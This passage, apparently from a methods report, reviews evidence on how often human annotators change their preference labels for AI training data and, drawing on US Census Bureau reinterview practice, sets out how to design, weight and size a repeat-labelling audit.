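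These percentages compare each answer with the person's most frequent answer, whereas the gross difference rate, g, compares one answer with another. If everyone is equally likely to depart from their usual answer, an average departure of 20 percent means a g of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 percent. If instead 40 percent of people choose at random and the rest never change, the average departure is still 20 percent but g is only 20 percent. If the observed shares are treated as probabilities, g is therefore between 6 and 11 percent for the steadiest comparison, where the average departure is 6 percent, and between 20 and 32 percent for the least steady, where it is 20 percent.

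Dropout was heavy here too. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but 404 of them gave valid answers in at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. The participants were members of the public deciding imaginary cases, and doctors who make such decisions might change their answers less often.

Keswani and colleagues then trained small models to predict each person's choices. One type of model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both changed than for people for whom neither changed. Part of that gap is unavoidable because the choices used to test the model were as unstable as those used to train it.

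Because annotators change more of their answers on difficult comparisons, a rate measured on one dataset may not hold for another. Suppose annotators change 1 percent of their answers on easy comparisons and 20 percent on contested ones. A dataset with four easy comparisons for every contested one would have a g of about 5 percent. With the proportions reversed, g would be about 16 percent for the same annotators. As a company's models improve, its annotators may become less consistent only because both responses are now good and the choice between them is closer.

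Political scientists have met the same problem in conjoint experiments, which are surveys that show respondents two profiles, such as those of candidates for office, and ask which they prefer. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) collected new data for eight prominent studies and closely reproduced the published results, but concluded that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random noise. They propose a correction for the resulting bias in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. In a lecture on the project, King (2025) said that the evidence came from more than 13 surveys, 9,472 respondents and 137,785 answers, and that researchers planning a new survey could measure the problem by adding one question.

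The conjoint results are useful for understanding preference data because they show that findings can replicate well despite noisy individual answers. A second survey can reproduce the average effect of a candidate's age or party even if many respondents would not repeat their own choices.

### Ratings repeated within minutes

The most favourable result comes from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how similar chatbot responses are to one another. Eight people from a university community rated pairs of responses from 1 (very different) to 5 (nearly identical). They first rated overall similarity. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form, which covers layout, sentence structure and tone.

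In each round, every annotator saw three pairs a second time with the two responses in reverse order. That gave 24 repeated ratings for each kind of similarity:

| Rating | Same score both times | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points |

Annotators repeated their exact score in 53 of 72 repeated ratings (74 percent), and none of the others moved by more than one point. The ratings therefore look fairly unstable if a one-point move counts as a change, and perfectly stable if it doesn't. Annotators agreed with themselves more closely than with each other, since two different annotators were within one point in only 78 to 84 percent of comparisons.

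Annotators rated at least 12 other items between an original and its repeat. Both rounds together took about an hour, and at that pace an annotator could reach the repeat in less than ten minutes. Some may have remembered their first score or the reasons for it. The sample is also small. None of the 72 ratings showed a larger change, but the true rate of such changes could still be about 4 percent, or higher if some annotators are less consistent than others.

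Qiu and colleagues told annotators to judge similarity without considering which response was better. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently, since an annotator can check whether both responses use bullet points or make the same recommendation. Choosing the better response also requires deciding how much each difference matters.

### Similar prompts are not repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in data that others had collected. They used PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses during conversations, and PluriHarms, in which annotators scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. In both datasets, they searched for pairs of similar prompts scored by the same annotator. To measure similarity, they used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then computed how close the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They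 kept pairs with a similarity above 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms.

Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was roughly one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets. By this rule, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7 percent) were inconsistent. The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs one counts. In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, reported in an appendix, 24,138 of 43,933 (54.9 percent) were inconsistent at the same thresholds.

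None of these percentages is a gross difference rate, because most of the pairs were not true repeats. The search compared prompts, so a PRISM pair could contain two different responses, and an annotator who scores those differently has not changed their mind. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses.

The PluriHarms figure has a related problem. Its 673 observations come from 100 annotators but only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful and should score higher. In one of those four, one prompt asked for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other asked for a more graphic account of the same kind of cruelty.

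Annotators scored the supposedly worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The researchers later classed these as consistent, since the annotators had responded to a real difference. But the earlier count of 240 inconsistencies included them because it was based only on the size of the gap.

The three pairs with equivalent requests give better evidence of instability. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of 281 observations, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5 percent. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to one request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The wording may still have affected the scores in a way the researchers did not intend. On average, annotators scored the first reactor prompt 14.9 points higher than the second. Random wavering would not shift the group's average in one direction, so many annotators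 evidently saw a difference.

### Forty-four genuine repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to the 44 true repeats, which had the same prompt, response and model. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 89 points one time and 15 another to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache.

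These examples prove that large changes happen, but we can't tell from them how often. The search began with pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so it left out every exchange that an annotator had scored about the same both times. The rate of large changes would be 44 percent if there were 56 such repeats, but 1 percent if there were 4,356.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no real preference. In 14 cases, they thought annotators had constructed a preference on the spot, and in four, that annotators had misread or misunderstood the task. One of those four was a score of 91 for a response that only repeated the user's words. The remaining case seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

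The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, partly because their method used the content of an exchange to decide whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They acknowledge that other people might sort borderline cases differently and that they could not observe what annotators were thinking. The setting may also have changed between scores. Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM's scores as holistic ratings within full conversations, so a greeting could have received a low score because of something elsewhere in the conversation.

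### Inconsistency and harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent annotators judge prompts less harshly, and that removing them changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Neither result is based on asking annotators the same question twice.

For these analyses, they had three language models assign the PluriHarms prompts to themes such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the themes on which all three models agreed. For each annotator who had scored at least five prompts on a theme, they computed the variance of those scores. They divided this by the variance expected from drawing the same number of prompts at random from everything the annotator had scored, and called the result the inconsistency ratio. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores varied about as much within the theme as across themes.

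Annotators with a ratio below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Because inconsistency goes along with more permissive judgements, the researchers concluded that it is not random noise around a shared view.

Another explanation, which does not involve instability, is that a theme can include both mild and severe prompts. Suppose one annotator gives every prompt about self-harm a score near 90, while a second gives low scores to requests for advice on staying safe and high scores to requests for dangerous instructions. The second annotator will have the higher ratio and the lower average harm score, even if both would repeat every answer exactly. Ghafouri and colleagues' own analysis of the seven prompt pairs supports the second annotator's approach, because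 they treat a question about self-injury as less harmful when the person says they want to avoid the risks.

To test the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view, with a score of 50 dividing harmful from not harmful. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from those with low ratios changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from those with high ratios changed it on 11.

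These counts are hard to match to the published 18.6 percent. That figure could be 17 prompts out of about 91, or 28 prompts (17 plus 11) out of about 150. If the set has about 150 prompts, removing the high-ratio annotators flipped only about 11 percent of verdicts, and the rest of the published figure comes from removing the low-ratio annotators. A comparison with randomly chosen halves of the annotators would also help, since some verdicts are so close that any change in the pool might flip them.

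Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a company could not use those traits to screen out people with high ratios in advance. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

### Replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues address the objection that errors cancel out when enough people label the data. They reply that only random errors cancel out, and that some inconsistencies depend on the wording or the situation. The reactor prompts support this reply, since a larger group of annotators would presumably have shown the same average shift. The link between the inconsistency ratio and lenient harm scores is weaker support because the ratio may not measure instability.

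A more technical objection is that existing statistical models can handle noisy labels, for instance by estimating each annotator's error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that different causes of noise need different treatment. A company might discard answers from people with no preference, but it should rewrite an instruction that annotators have misunderstood. It cannot tell from a single error rate which problem it has.

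The researchers argue against simple inattention as the explanation, because inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the prompts. This does not rule out inattention in the 44 genuine repeats. Eighteen of them involved greetings and other routine exchanges, where a bored annotator might move the slider without much thought, even after passing an occasional check.

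Ghafouri and colleagues address the cost of repeating items by saying that even a small set would be informative, though they do not know how small it could be. They also consider whether human feedback will matter less as developers train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but they argue that people's judgements still shape safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across the field or how much they affect finished models. They cannot answer the first question from their own data because neither dataset gives a rate for true repeats.

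### Reliable averages and missing repeats

Some studies report far higher reliability than any of these, but for a different quantity. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, annotators chose between two responses that placed an advertisement differently. The researchers repeatedly split these choices into random halves and estimated people's placement preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they did not.

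Those numbers mean that a second batch of labels from similar people would lead to nearly the same overall preferences, but not that an annotator would make the same choice twice. The two imaginary pools that both split 75 to 25 would each do well on this test if they were large enough, although only one gives stable answers. The researchers claim only that the aggregate is reproducible, which is what matters for ranking advertisements. A company that trains a model on individual labels, or tailors it to individual users, also needs to know whether individual choices are stable.

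Outsiders can rarely use existing data to measure how often annotators change their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used collections of human feedback seldom contain two ratings of the same output by the same person. AI companies have shown some interest in the question, and OpenAI helped fund the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. But that study drew its participants from a survey company's panel, and the other experiments with planned repeats recruited through Prolific or a university.

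Annotators who label data for AI companies may work under different conditions from those in the published studies. Long training and detailed guidelines could make their answers more consistent, while fatigue and closely matched responses could make them less so. A company therefore cannot safely assume that its annotators change their answers more or less often than the published rates.

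## Designing the repeat

A company has to run the repeat with its own annotators to learn how stable its preference labels are. The second round measures response variance only if it is run under the same conditions as the first, so most of the design work goes into matching those conditions.

### The 2022 follow-up

The US Census Bureau followed this principle, with some compromises, when it tested new questions in 2022 for the American Community Survey, a monthly survey of people and housing. It drew a separate sample of about 120,000 addresses, divided it among three versions of the questionnaire, and later telephoned households that had answered.

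Posey and colleagues set out the rules for these calls. The Bureau passed a household to the telephone interviewers at least 14 days after the first interview, and the interviewers had three weeks to complete the second. They asked for the person who had answered the first time. If that person was out, they arranged to call back, and they accepted another household member aged 15 or over only if the second attempt also failed. Statisticians then adjusted the weights of the completed reinterviews to compensate for households that did not take part.

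Interviewers repeated the original question about self-employment income to see whether people answered it consistently. For public assistance, they instead asked a question from another survey, which the Bureau considers more accurate but more burdensome, to measure bias. Measuring only consistency or bias on each topic kept the call short and made people less likely to end it early.

Salvucci and colleagues reproduce Forsman and Schreiner's 1991 list of design choices: how to select the sample, who asks the questions, who answers them, what the questionnaire contains, whether to reconcile the answers, and whether to interview by telephone or in person. Annotators usually work alone at a screen, so for preference labels, choices about software replace those about interviewers.

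### Drawing the comparisons

The auditor should draw comparisons at random and record each one's probability of selection. A hand-picked sample, or one limited to comparisons that looked doubtful, cannot show how often labels change in the whole dataset.

Items don't all need the same probability of being selected for the repeat. In its quality checks on the Current Population Survey, the Census Bureau selects interviewers with less than five years' experience more often than others, then corrects for this by weighting each case by one divided by its probability of selection. If the Bureau picked one in ten interviewers and then one in five of each selected interviewer's cases, each case would have a 1 in 50 probability of selection and a weight of 50.

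For preference data, the auditor can first sort the comparisons into groups by type of task, such as coding or creative writing, and by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. Sampling separately from each group guarantees enough repeats in the small ones. Suppose annotators marked 80,000 of a month's 100,000 choices "much better" and 20,000 "slightly better", and the auditor repeats 500 of each:

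| First answer | Comparisons in the month | Repeated | Changed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 80,000 | 500 | 75 | 160 |
| Slightly better | 20,000 | 500 | 175 | 40 |

The results need weighting because slight preferences make up half of the repeats but only a fifth of the data. Of the 1,000 repeated answers, 250 changed, an unweighted gross difference rate of 25 percent. With weights, the changed answers represent 12,000 + 7,000 = 19,000 of the month's 100,000 comparisons, a rate of 19 percent. The same weights should be applied to all four cells of the two-by-two table so that the index of inconsistency also describes the month.

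The auditor should draw the sample after the first labels are in. If the sample already exists while annotators are working, someone may treat those comparisons with special care. *Reinterview Detection and Prevention at Census* (Dajani and Marquette, 2015) lists a similar change among the Bureau's plans. The Bureau had selected cases for reinterview in advance, and it planned to select them once the interview was complete. An auditor who sorts by stated strength has to wait for the first answers anyway.

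An audit of training data should cover all the labels that the company trains on, including those from an annotator's first day. A 1991 reinterview of recent college graduates left out everyone interviewed in the first three weeks, when the interviewers knew the survey less well, so its results describe only the survey's better weeks. If the company discards labels from people who fail attention checks, the auditor should draw the sample after that step.

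### How long to wait

Posey and colleagues explain the 14-day minimum and the three-week limit as a compromise, because people are more likely to repeat a remembered answer after a short gap and their circumstances are more likely to have changed after a long one. Gaps in education surveys have varied widely. Salvucci and colleagues mention reinterviews of parents after 14 to 20 days and of students after one to three months.

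Two experiments found that annotators were less consistent when more time passed before they repeated a task. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people rate how positive or negative words and phrases were. They presented 180 of the terms twice to the same people, from a few minutes to a few days apart, and 37 percent of the repeated ratings differed. Averaged over 12-hour periods, the results showed more changes at longer intervals. Abercrombie and colleagues describe an experiment from 2010 in which annotators marked which words in a text corresponded to which words in its translation. Consistency fell steadily as the gap increased from one week to two weeks to a month.

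This pattern has at least two explanations. Annotators may forget their first answers, in which case the short gaps made their answers look too stable. Or their judgement may drift, in which case the long gaps measured more than the randomness of a single answer. Neither experiment distinguishes these explanations or shows a point at which the rate levels off. Both are evidence against the usual practice of repeating items in the same session.

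The census limits the gap between interviews because a person's circumstances can change, for example if they start a business. This reason is weaker for preference labels, since the two responses in a comparison stay the same. Annotators can still change, though. After a month of reading answers from a better model, they may judge last month's responses more harshly, and new guidelines may have taught them to care about different things. The census window, which allows repeats from day 14 to day 35, is a reasonable starting point.

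An auditor can also test whether the gap matters by assigning it at random, for example by repeating half of the comparisons after two weeks and half after four. If the rates are similar, the choice of gap matters little within that range. If the four-week rate is clearly higher, the company should state the gap whenever it quotes either rate. The software has to assign the gaps, because annotators who come back late may differ from those who come back early.

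### Hiding the first answer

An annotator who can see an earlier choice can copy it. Salvucci and colleagues describe this risk in a survey that the Census Bureau mailed to schools twice. Some respondents might have photocopied the first questionnaire and consulted the copy, although the researchers thought this could explain only a small part of the consistency they found.

Annotation software makes it easier for annotators to copy their earlier answers. Many tools may keep a list of completed work, save the notes in which annotators justify their choices, or mark an item as already rated. The auditor needs to switch these features off for repeated comparisons, along with any warning that a new answer conflicts with an old one. Managers and reviewers should not discuss the selected comparisons with the annotators between rounds. Even with these precautions, some annotators will remember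 what they chose.

When the company hires annotators, it can tell them that some comparisons will recur and that changed answers won't affect their pay. This is fairer than secrecy, and it removes a reason to keep private notes of earlier answers. The company does not need to tell them which comparisons are repeats.

If an annotation company lets a reviewer overrule labels before it stores them, the auditor should compare the annotator's two original choices. Otherwise the result will partly reflect the reviewer's consistency. In the 2022 test, the Bureau similarly left out most of its usual corrections and did not fill in missing answers, because it wanted to study what respondents had reported.

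### Freezing the task

The repeated comparison should look the way it did the first time. The auditor has to store the text of both responses, because asking the chatbot again would usually produce different ones. Annotators also need the same conversation history, formatting, answer options and time limit. If a response contains a link, the auditor should save a copy of the linked page, since its content may change.

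Small differences in procedure can matter, although it is hard to say how much. In the early 1990s, the Schools and Staffing Survey tried using the same method for both rounds, and schools that answered by post both times were more consistent than schools that answered by telephone both times. But the schools were not randomly assigned to a method. Those that returned the first questionnaire by post may have been more careful to begin with, and answering by post also gave people time to look up their records.

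The 2022 follow-up broke the rule about keeping the method the same. People had first answered online, on paper or to a visiting interviewer, but the Bureau conducted all the second interviews by telephone. This was tolerable for the Bureau's main purpose, which was to learn whether one wording gave more consistent answers than another, because both wordings went through the same change. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company that wants to know how often labels actually change.

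Guidelines are the hardest thing to hold constant. A company may revise them every few weeks, and showing annotators the old version does not make them forget the new one. The simplest solution is to schedule the audit between revisions. If a revision comes between the original answer and the repeat, the auditor should record which version was in force for each answer. The affected repeats should be reported separately, because a change from A to B may mean that the annotator learned the new rule.

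### Ordinary work or an invitation

The auditor can mix repeats into the annotators' normal work or invite people back for a special session. The Census Bureau has to hold a special session because it has no other reason to call a household again so soon. Abercrombie and colleagues also held a special session, and lost almost half of their annotators.

Surveys with official backing retain more people but still lose some. In the Schools and Staffing Survey's reinterviews from 1987 to 1994, between 62 and 94 percent of those selected took part. Salvucci and colleagues warn that these losses are harder to treat as random than losses in a first interview, because the people selected already know what the interview is like. Those who found it tedious may be the ones who refuse, and they may also have answered the least carefully the first time.

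A company with a standing workforce can avoid much of this by placing each repeat in the annotator's queue among new comparisons. The annotator works under the usual conditions for the usual pay and has no special session to decline. The repeats should appear at random points in the working day. If they always came first, rested annotators would repeat comparisons they had originally judged when tired.

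Repeats also have to make up a small part of the queue, because an annotator who notices several familiar comparisons in an hour will start looking for more.

### Annotators who have left

The 2022 interviewers could accept another member of the household because the questions were mostly about facts a relative might know. But only Ana can say which response she would prefer today. If a colleague answers in her place, the result measures disagreement between annotators, so the auditor has to leave it out of the gross difference rate.

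Some annotators will have left before the repeat is due. The auditor can offer them a paid session using the same software, and can select extra comparisons at the start to allow for losses. A 1991 reinterview study of recent graduates, for example, selected 583 people to get 500 interviews. Extra comparisons help keep the sample large enough, but they don't correct for any differences between the annotators who leave and those who stay.

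Weights can help when some groups of annotators return less often than others. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 comparisons with equal probability, 600 from experienced annotators and 400 from newcomers. Many newcomers have left, so the auditor gets repeat answers for only 200 of their comparisons, against 540 for the experienced annotators. The experienced annotators change 108 answers (20 percent) and the newcomers change 70 (35 percent). The unweighted rate is 178 out of 740, or 24 percent, which gives too little weight to the newcomers. If each repeat from an experienced annotator counts as 600/540 and each repeat from a newcomer as 400/200, the rate is 26 percent.

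This adjustment assumes that the newcomers who left would have changed the same share of their answers as those who stayed. The auditor can't check that, but can calculate how much it might affect the rate. If none of the 260 missing answers would have changed, the rate for all 1,000 would be 17.8 percent. If half of them would have changed, which is the most that independent repeats can produce on average, it would be 30.8 percent. A company that publishes the 26 percent should publish this range as well. It should also use the first-round data to check whether the people who left worked faster than the others or agreed less with their colleagues.

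### Swapping the sides

Annotators may favour a response because of its position, for example because they read the left one first. The auditor can look for such effects by randomly dividing the repeats into two groups, keeping the responses in their original positions in one group and swapping them in the other. For the swapped repeats, the auditor records which response the annotator chose, regardless of the side it was on.

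Only the unchanged arm is a repeat in the census sense. Swapping the sides alters the question slightly, so a changed answer may come from the new layout or from ordinary inconsistency. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues shuffled the patients' order every time, so its rates include any effect of order.

Let a be an annotator's chance of choosing a particular response when it is on the left, and b the chance when it is on the right. Suppose the response starts on each side half the time and the two answers are independent. The expected gross difference rates are:

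unchanged arm: a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)

swapped arm: a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves (a − b)². The gap between the arms is therefore the square of the position effect:

| Chance of choosing the response on the left (a) | Chance on the right (b) | Unchanged arm | Swapped arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% | 68% |
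| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last row shows an annotator who always picks the left response without reading. In an audit with only unchanged repeats, this person would appear perfectly consistent. The swapped arm reveals the habit, and the disagreement rate there can exceed 50 percent because the probability of choosing a given response is no longer the same in both rounds.

Moderate effects are much harder to detect. In the second row, moving a response from right to left raises its chance of being chosen by 20 points, yet the arms differ by only 4 points. If all annotators lean the same way, the first round alone gives a better test. When the software places responses at random, the left one should win half the time if position has no effect, but in the second row it would win 60 percent of the time. The swapped arm is more useful when some annotators favour the left and others the right.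 Their habits cancel out in the overall count of left and right choices, but every habit widens the gap between the arms because the gap depends on the square of each annotator's position effect.

The average of the two arms is the rate at which labels would change if the software chose the sides at random each time. A company that shuffles the sides for every annotator can use this average to describe how stable its labels are, and the unchanged arm alone to describe how consistent its annotators are when the sides stay the same.

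Memory, as well as position, may contribute to the difference between the arms. Annotators may be less likely to recognise a comparison when its sides have been swapped, and so less likely to repeat a remembered answer. They would then change their choices more often in the swapped arm even if position had no effect.

### Another annotator or an expert

Some of the selected comparisons can also go to a second annotator, picked at random by the software from those qualified for the task. This measures how often annotators disagree with one another on the same material, in the same weeks and under the same guidelines as the repeats. For any one comparison, the expected disagreement between two annotators equals the within-annotator rate plus twice the variance of the annotators' probabilities. The excess therefore comes from lasting differences between people, such as those in the imaginary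 pool with two fixed camps.

An expert ruling instead tests for bias, as the more accurate question about public assistance did in the 2022 follow-up. The expert could have more time, reference works and the means to run any code in the responses, but should not see the annotator's choice before ruling.

This arm makes sense for comparisons with a checkable answer, such as two solutions to an equation, but not for the tenant's two replies. The auditor should report its results separately from the gross difference rate, because an annotator who gives the same answer twice can still be wrong.

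Either arm can start as soon as the first label is in, because the people answering have no earlier choice to remember. An auditor who also wants to ask the original annotators why they changed their minds has to wait until they have given their second answers.

### Checking for fraud separately

The Census Bureau's experience with invented interviews suggests that measuring inconsistency and catching annotators who click at random require separate sets of repeats, with different samples, timetables and managers.

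A measurement sample has to represent all the labels, which makes it poor at finding rare misconduct. *Using Statistical Models for Sample Design of a Reinterview Program* reports that the Census Bureau randomly selected about 45,000 Current Population Survey cases for reinterview between January 2004 and June 2006 and confirmed falsification in only 43, or about 0.1 percent. The researchers looked for ways to direct reinterviews towards suspicious cases, using details such as the length of the interview and the interviewer's experience. Earlier trials that targeted interviewers with unusual records, such as many short interviews or missing telephone numbers, seemed to find more falsification than random selection did. However, the gross difference rate from a targeted sample would be a poor estimate of the rate for ordinary interviews.

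The timetables also conflict. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *The Census Bureau Needs to Improve Its Performance Management Processes* (2023) describes a goal of finishing these quality checks within 14 days, partly so that falsified interviews can be found and redone sooner. The 2022 follow-up, by contrast, allowed no calls until 14 days had passed. The Bureau often missed its goal. In 2019, its checks on the American Housing Survey took about 47 days on average because it was short of staff.

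Who should manage the checks became a public controversy in 2013, when the *New York Post* alleged that Census Bureau staff in Philadelphia had faked interviews and so lowered the unemployment rate before the 2012 presidential election. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Unsubstantiated Allegations that the Philadelphia Regional Office Manipulated the Unemployment Survey* (2014) found no evidence for this. The investigators calculated that lowering the rate this way would have required 78 interviewers to work together and misreport every unemployed person in their samples.

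In the Census Bureau's reinterview programme, the same supervisors ran the interviews and the checks on them, and the Bureau judged those supervisors partly by how well their interviewers performed. A supervisor who reported a falsified interview could therefore damage their own record. The House Oversight Committee also objected, in *U.S. Census Bureau* (2014), that reinterviews stayed within the original interviewer's chain of command. According to Dajani and Marquette, the Bureau began moving the survey's reinterviews to its telephone centres in July 2014 to make them more independent. When the centres can't complete a case, it now goes to an interviewer under different supervisors.

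At a company that labels data, the manager of an annotation team has a conflict of interest if they also run the repeat audit. The manager benefits from a low rate of changed answers, and can get one by choosing easy comparisons or reminding annotators to be consistent. A separate group should draw the sample and analyse the results.

Annotators who expect to lose work for changing their answers may keep notes or adopt a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response. This would make their answers more consistent but less useful. Managers should therefore see the audit's results for groups and types of task, not for named annotators.

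The fraud team can use evidence that doesn't depend on repeats, such as the time spent on each comparison or the number completed in a day. The 2014 investigation described a similar warning sign that supervisors had overlooked. One interviewer, whom the Bureau later dismissed for repeated falsification, had 99 cases in a month when the average in his region was about 30. Even direct evidence, such as a household saying that no interviewer ever called, needs careful follow-up, and a changed preference is much weaker evidence than that. In November 2016, checks on 1,629 Current Population Survey cases raised suspicions about 67 interviewers, and the Bureau confirmed falsification by one.

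If the fraud team confirms that an annotator clicked at random, the auditor should exclude that person's repeats from the audit if the company removes their labels from the training data, and keep the repeats otherwise.

### The procedure step by step

1. Appoint an auditor who does not manage the annotators. Before the first repeat, write down which labels the audit covers, how to code the answers and which results the company will report.
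2. Tell all annotators that some comparisons recur, that they will receive the usual pay for them and that changed answers carry no penalty.
3. Wait until the first labels have passed the company's normal filters. Sort them by type of task and stated strength of preference, draw a random sample from each group, and record every comparison's probability of selection.
4. Assign each selected comparison at random to the unchanged arm or the swapped arm. If the audit also tests the length of the gap, assign that at random too.
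5. Save the prompt, both responses, their positions, the earlier conversation, any linked pages, the guidelines and the version of the software.
6. Hide the first answer, the annotator's notes and any sign that the comparison is a repeat.
7. From day 14, place each repeat at a random point in the original annotator's ordinary queue. Close the window on day 35.
8. Offer annotators who have left a paid session with the same software. Record an answer as missing if the original annotator does not give it.
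9. Store the second answer exactly as the annotator gave it. Ask about reasons only after that.
10. Send comparisons to a second annotator or an expert if the company wants those arms, and keep their answers in separate tables.
11. Weight each completed repeat by one divided by its probability of selection, then adjust for missing answers within groups such as newcomers and experienced annotators.
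12. Make a table of first and second answers for each arm. Calculate the gross difference rate, the net difference rate and the index of inconsistency, and report them with the coding, the gap and the share of repeats completed.

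## Sample sizes and costs

A company that labels 100,000 comparisons can estimate how often its annotators change their answers by having them label 800 to 1,600 of the comparisons again. At the prices researchers report for preference labels, this would cost about $2,000 in annotator pay. An audit becomes expensive only when the company wants separate rates for many groups or wants to detect small differences.

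### Precision of a single rate

Each repeated answer either changes or stays the same, so estimating the gross difference rate, g, is like estimating a candidate's share of the vote from a poll. If the repeats are independent, the number required is

n = 1.96² × g(1 − g) / d²

where d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95 percent confidence interval. The auditor has to guess g in advance, and the published studies make 25 percent a reasonable guess. For a margin of 3 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0009, or about 800. A wrong guess does little harm, since even a g of 50 percent, the worst case, would require only 1,067.

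Because the margin is squared, halving it takes four times as many repeats. A pilot of 200 gives a margin of 6 points, enough to tell a rate of 10 percent from one of 25 percent. The 75 repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, of which 51 stayed the same, give a margin of about 10 points, hence the range of 57 to 77 percent mentioned earlier. (The range is lopsided because the usual method for small samples pulls it slightly towards 50 percent.)

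When the auditor assigns response codes at random, the index of inconsistency is twice g, so its margin of error is also twice as wide. If 800 repeats give a g of 23 percent, the index is 46 percent with a margin of about 6 points, and the auditor can't tell whether it falls in the Census Bureau's moderate or high band.

Rare labels need a smaller margin of error. If 4 percent of judgements about unsafe responses change, a margin of 3 points is too wide to be useful, and narrowing it to 1 point takes about 1,480 repeats.

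### Dataset size and subgroups

The formula does not include the size of the dataset. A correction for small datasets divides n by 1 + (n − 1)/N, where N is the number of comparisons in the dataset. It lowers the 800 repeats to 794 for a dataset of 100,000, to 741 for 10,000 and to 445 for 1,000. The correction applies only if the company wants to know how many labels would change in one particular second round. Repeating all 1,000 comparisons would give that number exactly, but the number would be slightly different in another round because the answers vary at random.

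The fraction of respondents reinterviewed matters little, as the education surveys that Salvucci and colleagues describe show. In 1990–91, the Schools and Staffing Survey selected 980 teachers for reinterview, about 1 percent of those who had answered. A 1992 reinterview of people who had left teaching selected 747, or 49 percent. After refusals, these samples yielded roughly 810 and 690 reinterviews, so they measured g about equally well.

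An audit needs more repeats if the company wants separate rates for subgroups. Each rate reported to within 3 percentage points requires its own 800 repeats, so five types of task require 4,000. Splitting each type into strong and slight preferences raises the total to 8,000.

Unequal sampling can reduce this problem. In the earlier example of a month's labels, the auditor repeated 500 strong preferences and 500 slight ones, although slight preferences were a fifth of the data. Sampling in proportion would have given 800 strong preferences and 200 slight ones. The equal split reduces the margin for slight preferences from 6.6 points to 4.2, while the margin for the whole month rises only from 2.4 points to 2.6.

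### Several repeats from one annotator

Repeats from the same annotator resemble one another, because some people change their minds more than others. Twenty repeats from one person therefore reveal less about annotators in general than one repeat from each of twenty people. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of repeats per annotator, and ρ is the correlation between any two repeats from the same annotator. With 20 repeats each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the number of repeats needed rises from 800 to 1,560, which requires 78 annotators. Even a correlation of 0.05 means that individual annotators' rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points around the average of 25 percent.

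Spreading the repeats over more people is the cheapest remedy:

| Repeats per annotator | Design effect | Repeats in total | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 960 | 192 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 1,560 | 78 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 4,760 | 48 |

With 40 annotators or fewer, no number of repeats would bring the margin down to 3 points.

That limit applies when the auditor wants to generalise to other annotators, such as next year's recruits. If the auditor wants to describe only the labels these annotators produced, 800 repeats drawn at random from everyone's work are enough, as long as nothing, such as illness that week, affects a person's whole second round. A small team may have to settle for this narrower aim. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a project to build reward models, reports fewer than 20 trained annotators over about nine months.

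The assumed correlation of 0.05 may be too high. In the four-task study by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 annotators changed between 18.5 and 32.5 percent of their answers, a range of 14 points. With a correlation of 0.05, the range among 16 people would typically exceed 30 points. But those 16 had stayed to the end of a long study and may have been unusually alike. An auditor can estimate the correlation from a pilot, and until then planning for 1,560 is safer.

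Clustering also makes the 75-choice result less precise, because the choices came from ten people. With the same correlation, they give about as much information as 57 independent choices, and the range widens to 55–79 percent.

### Comparing two sets of guidelines

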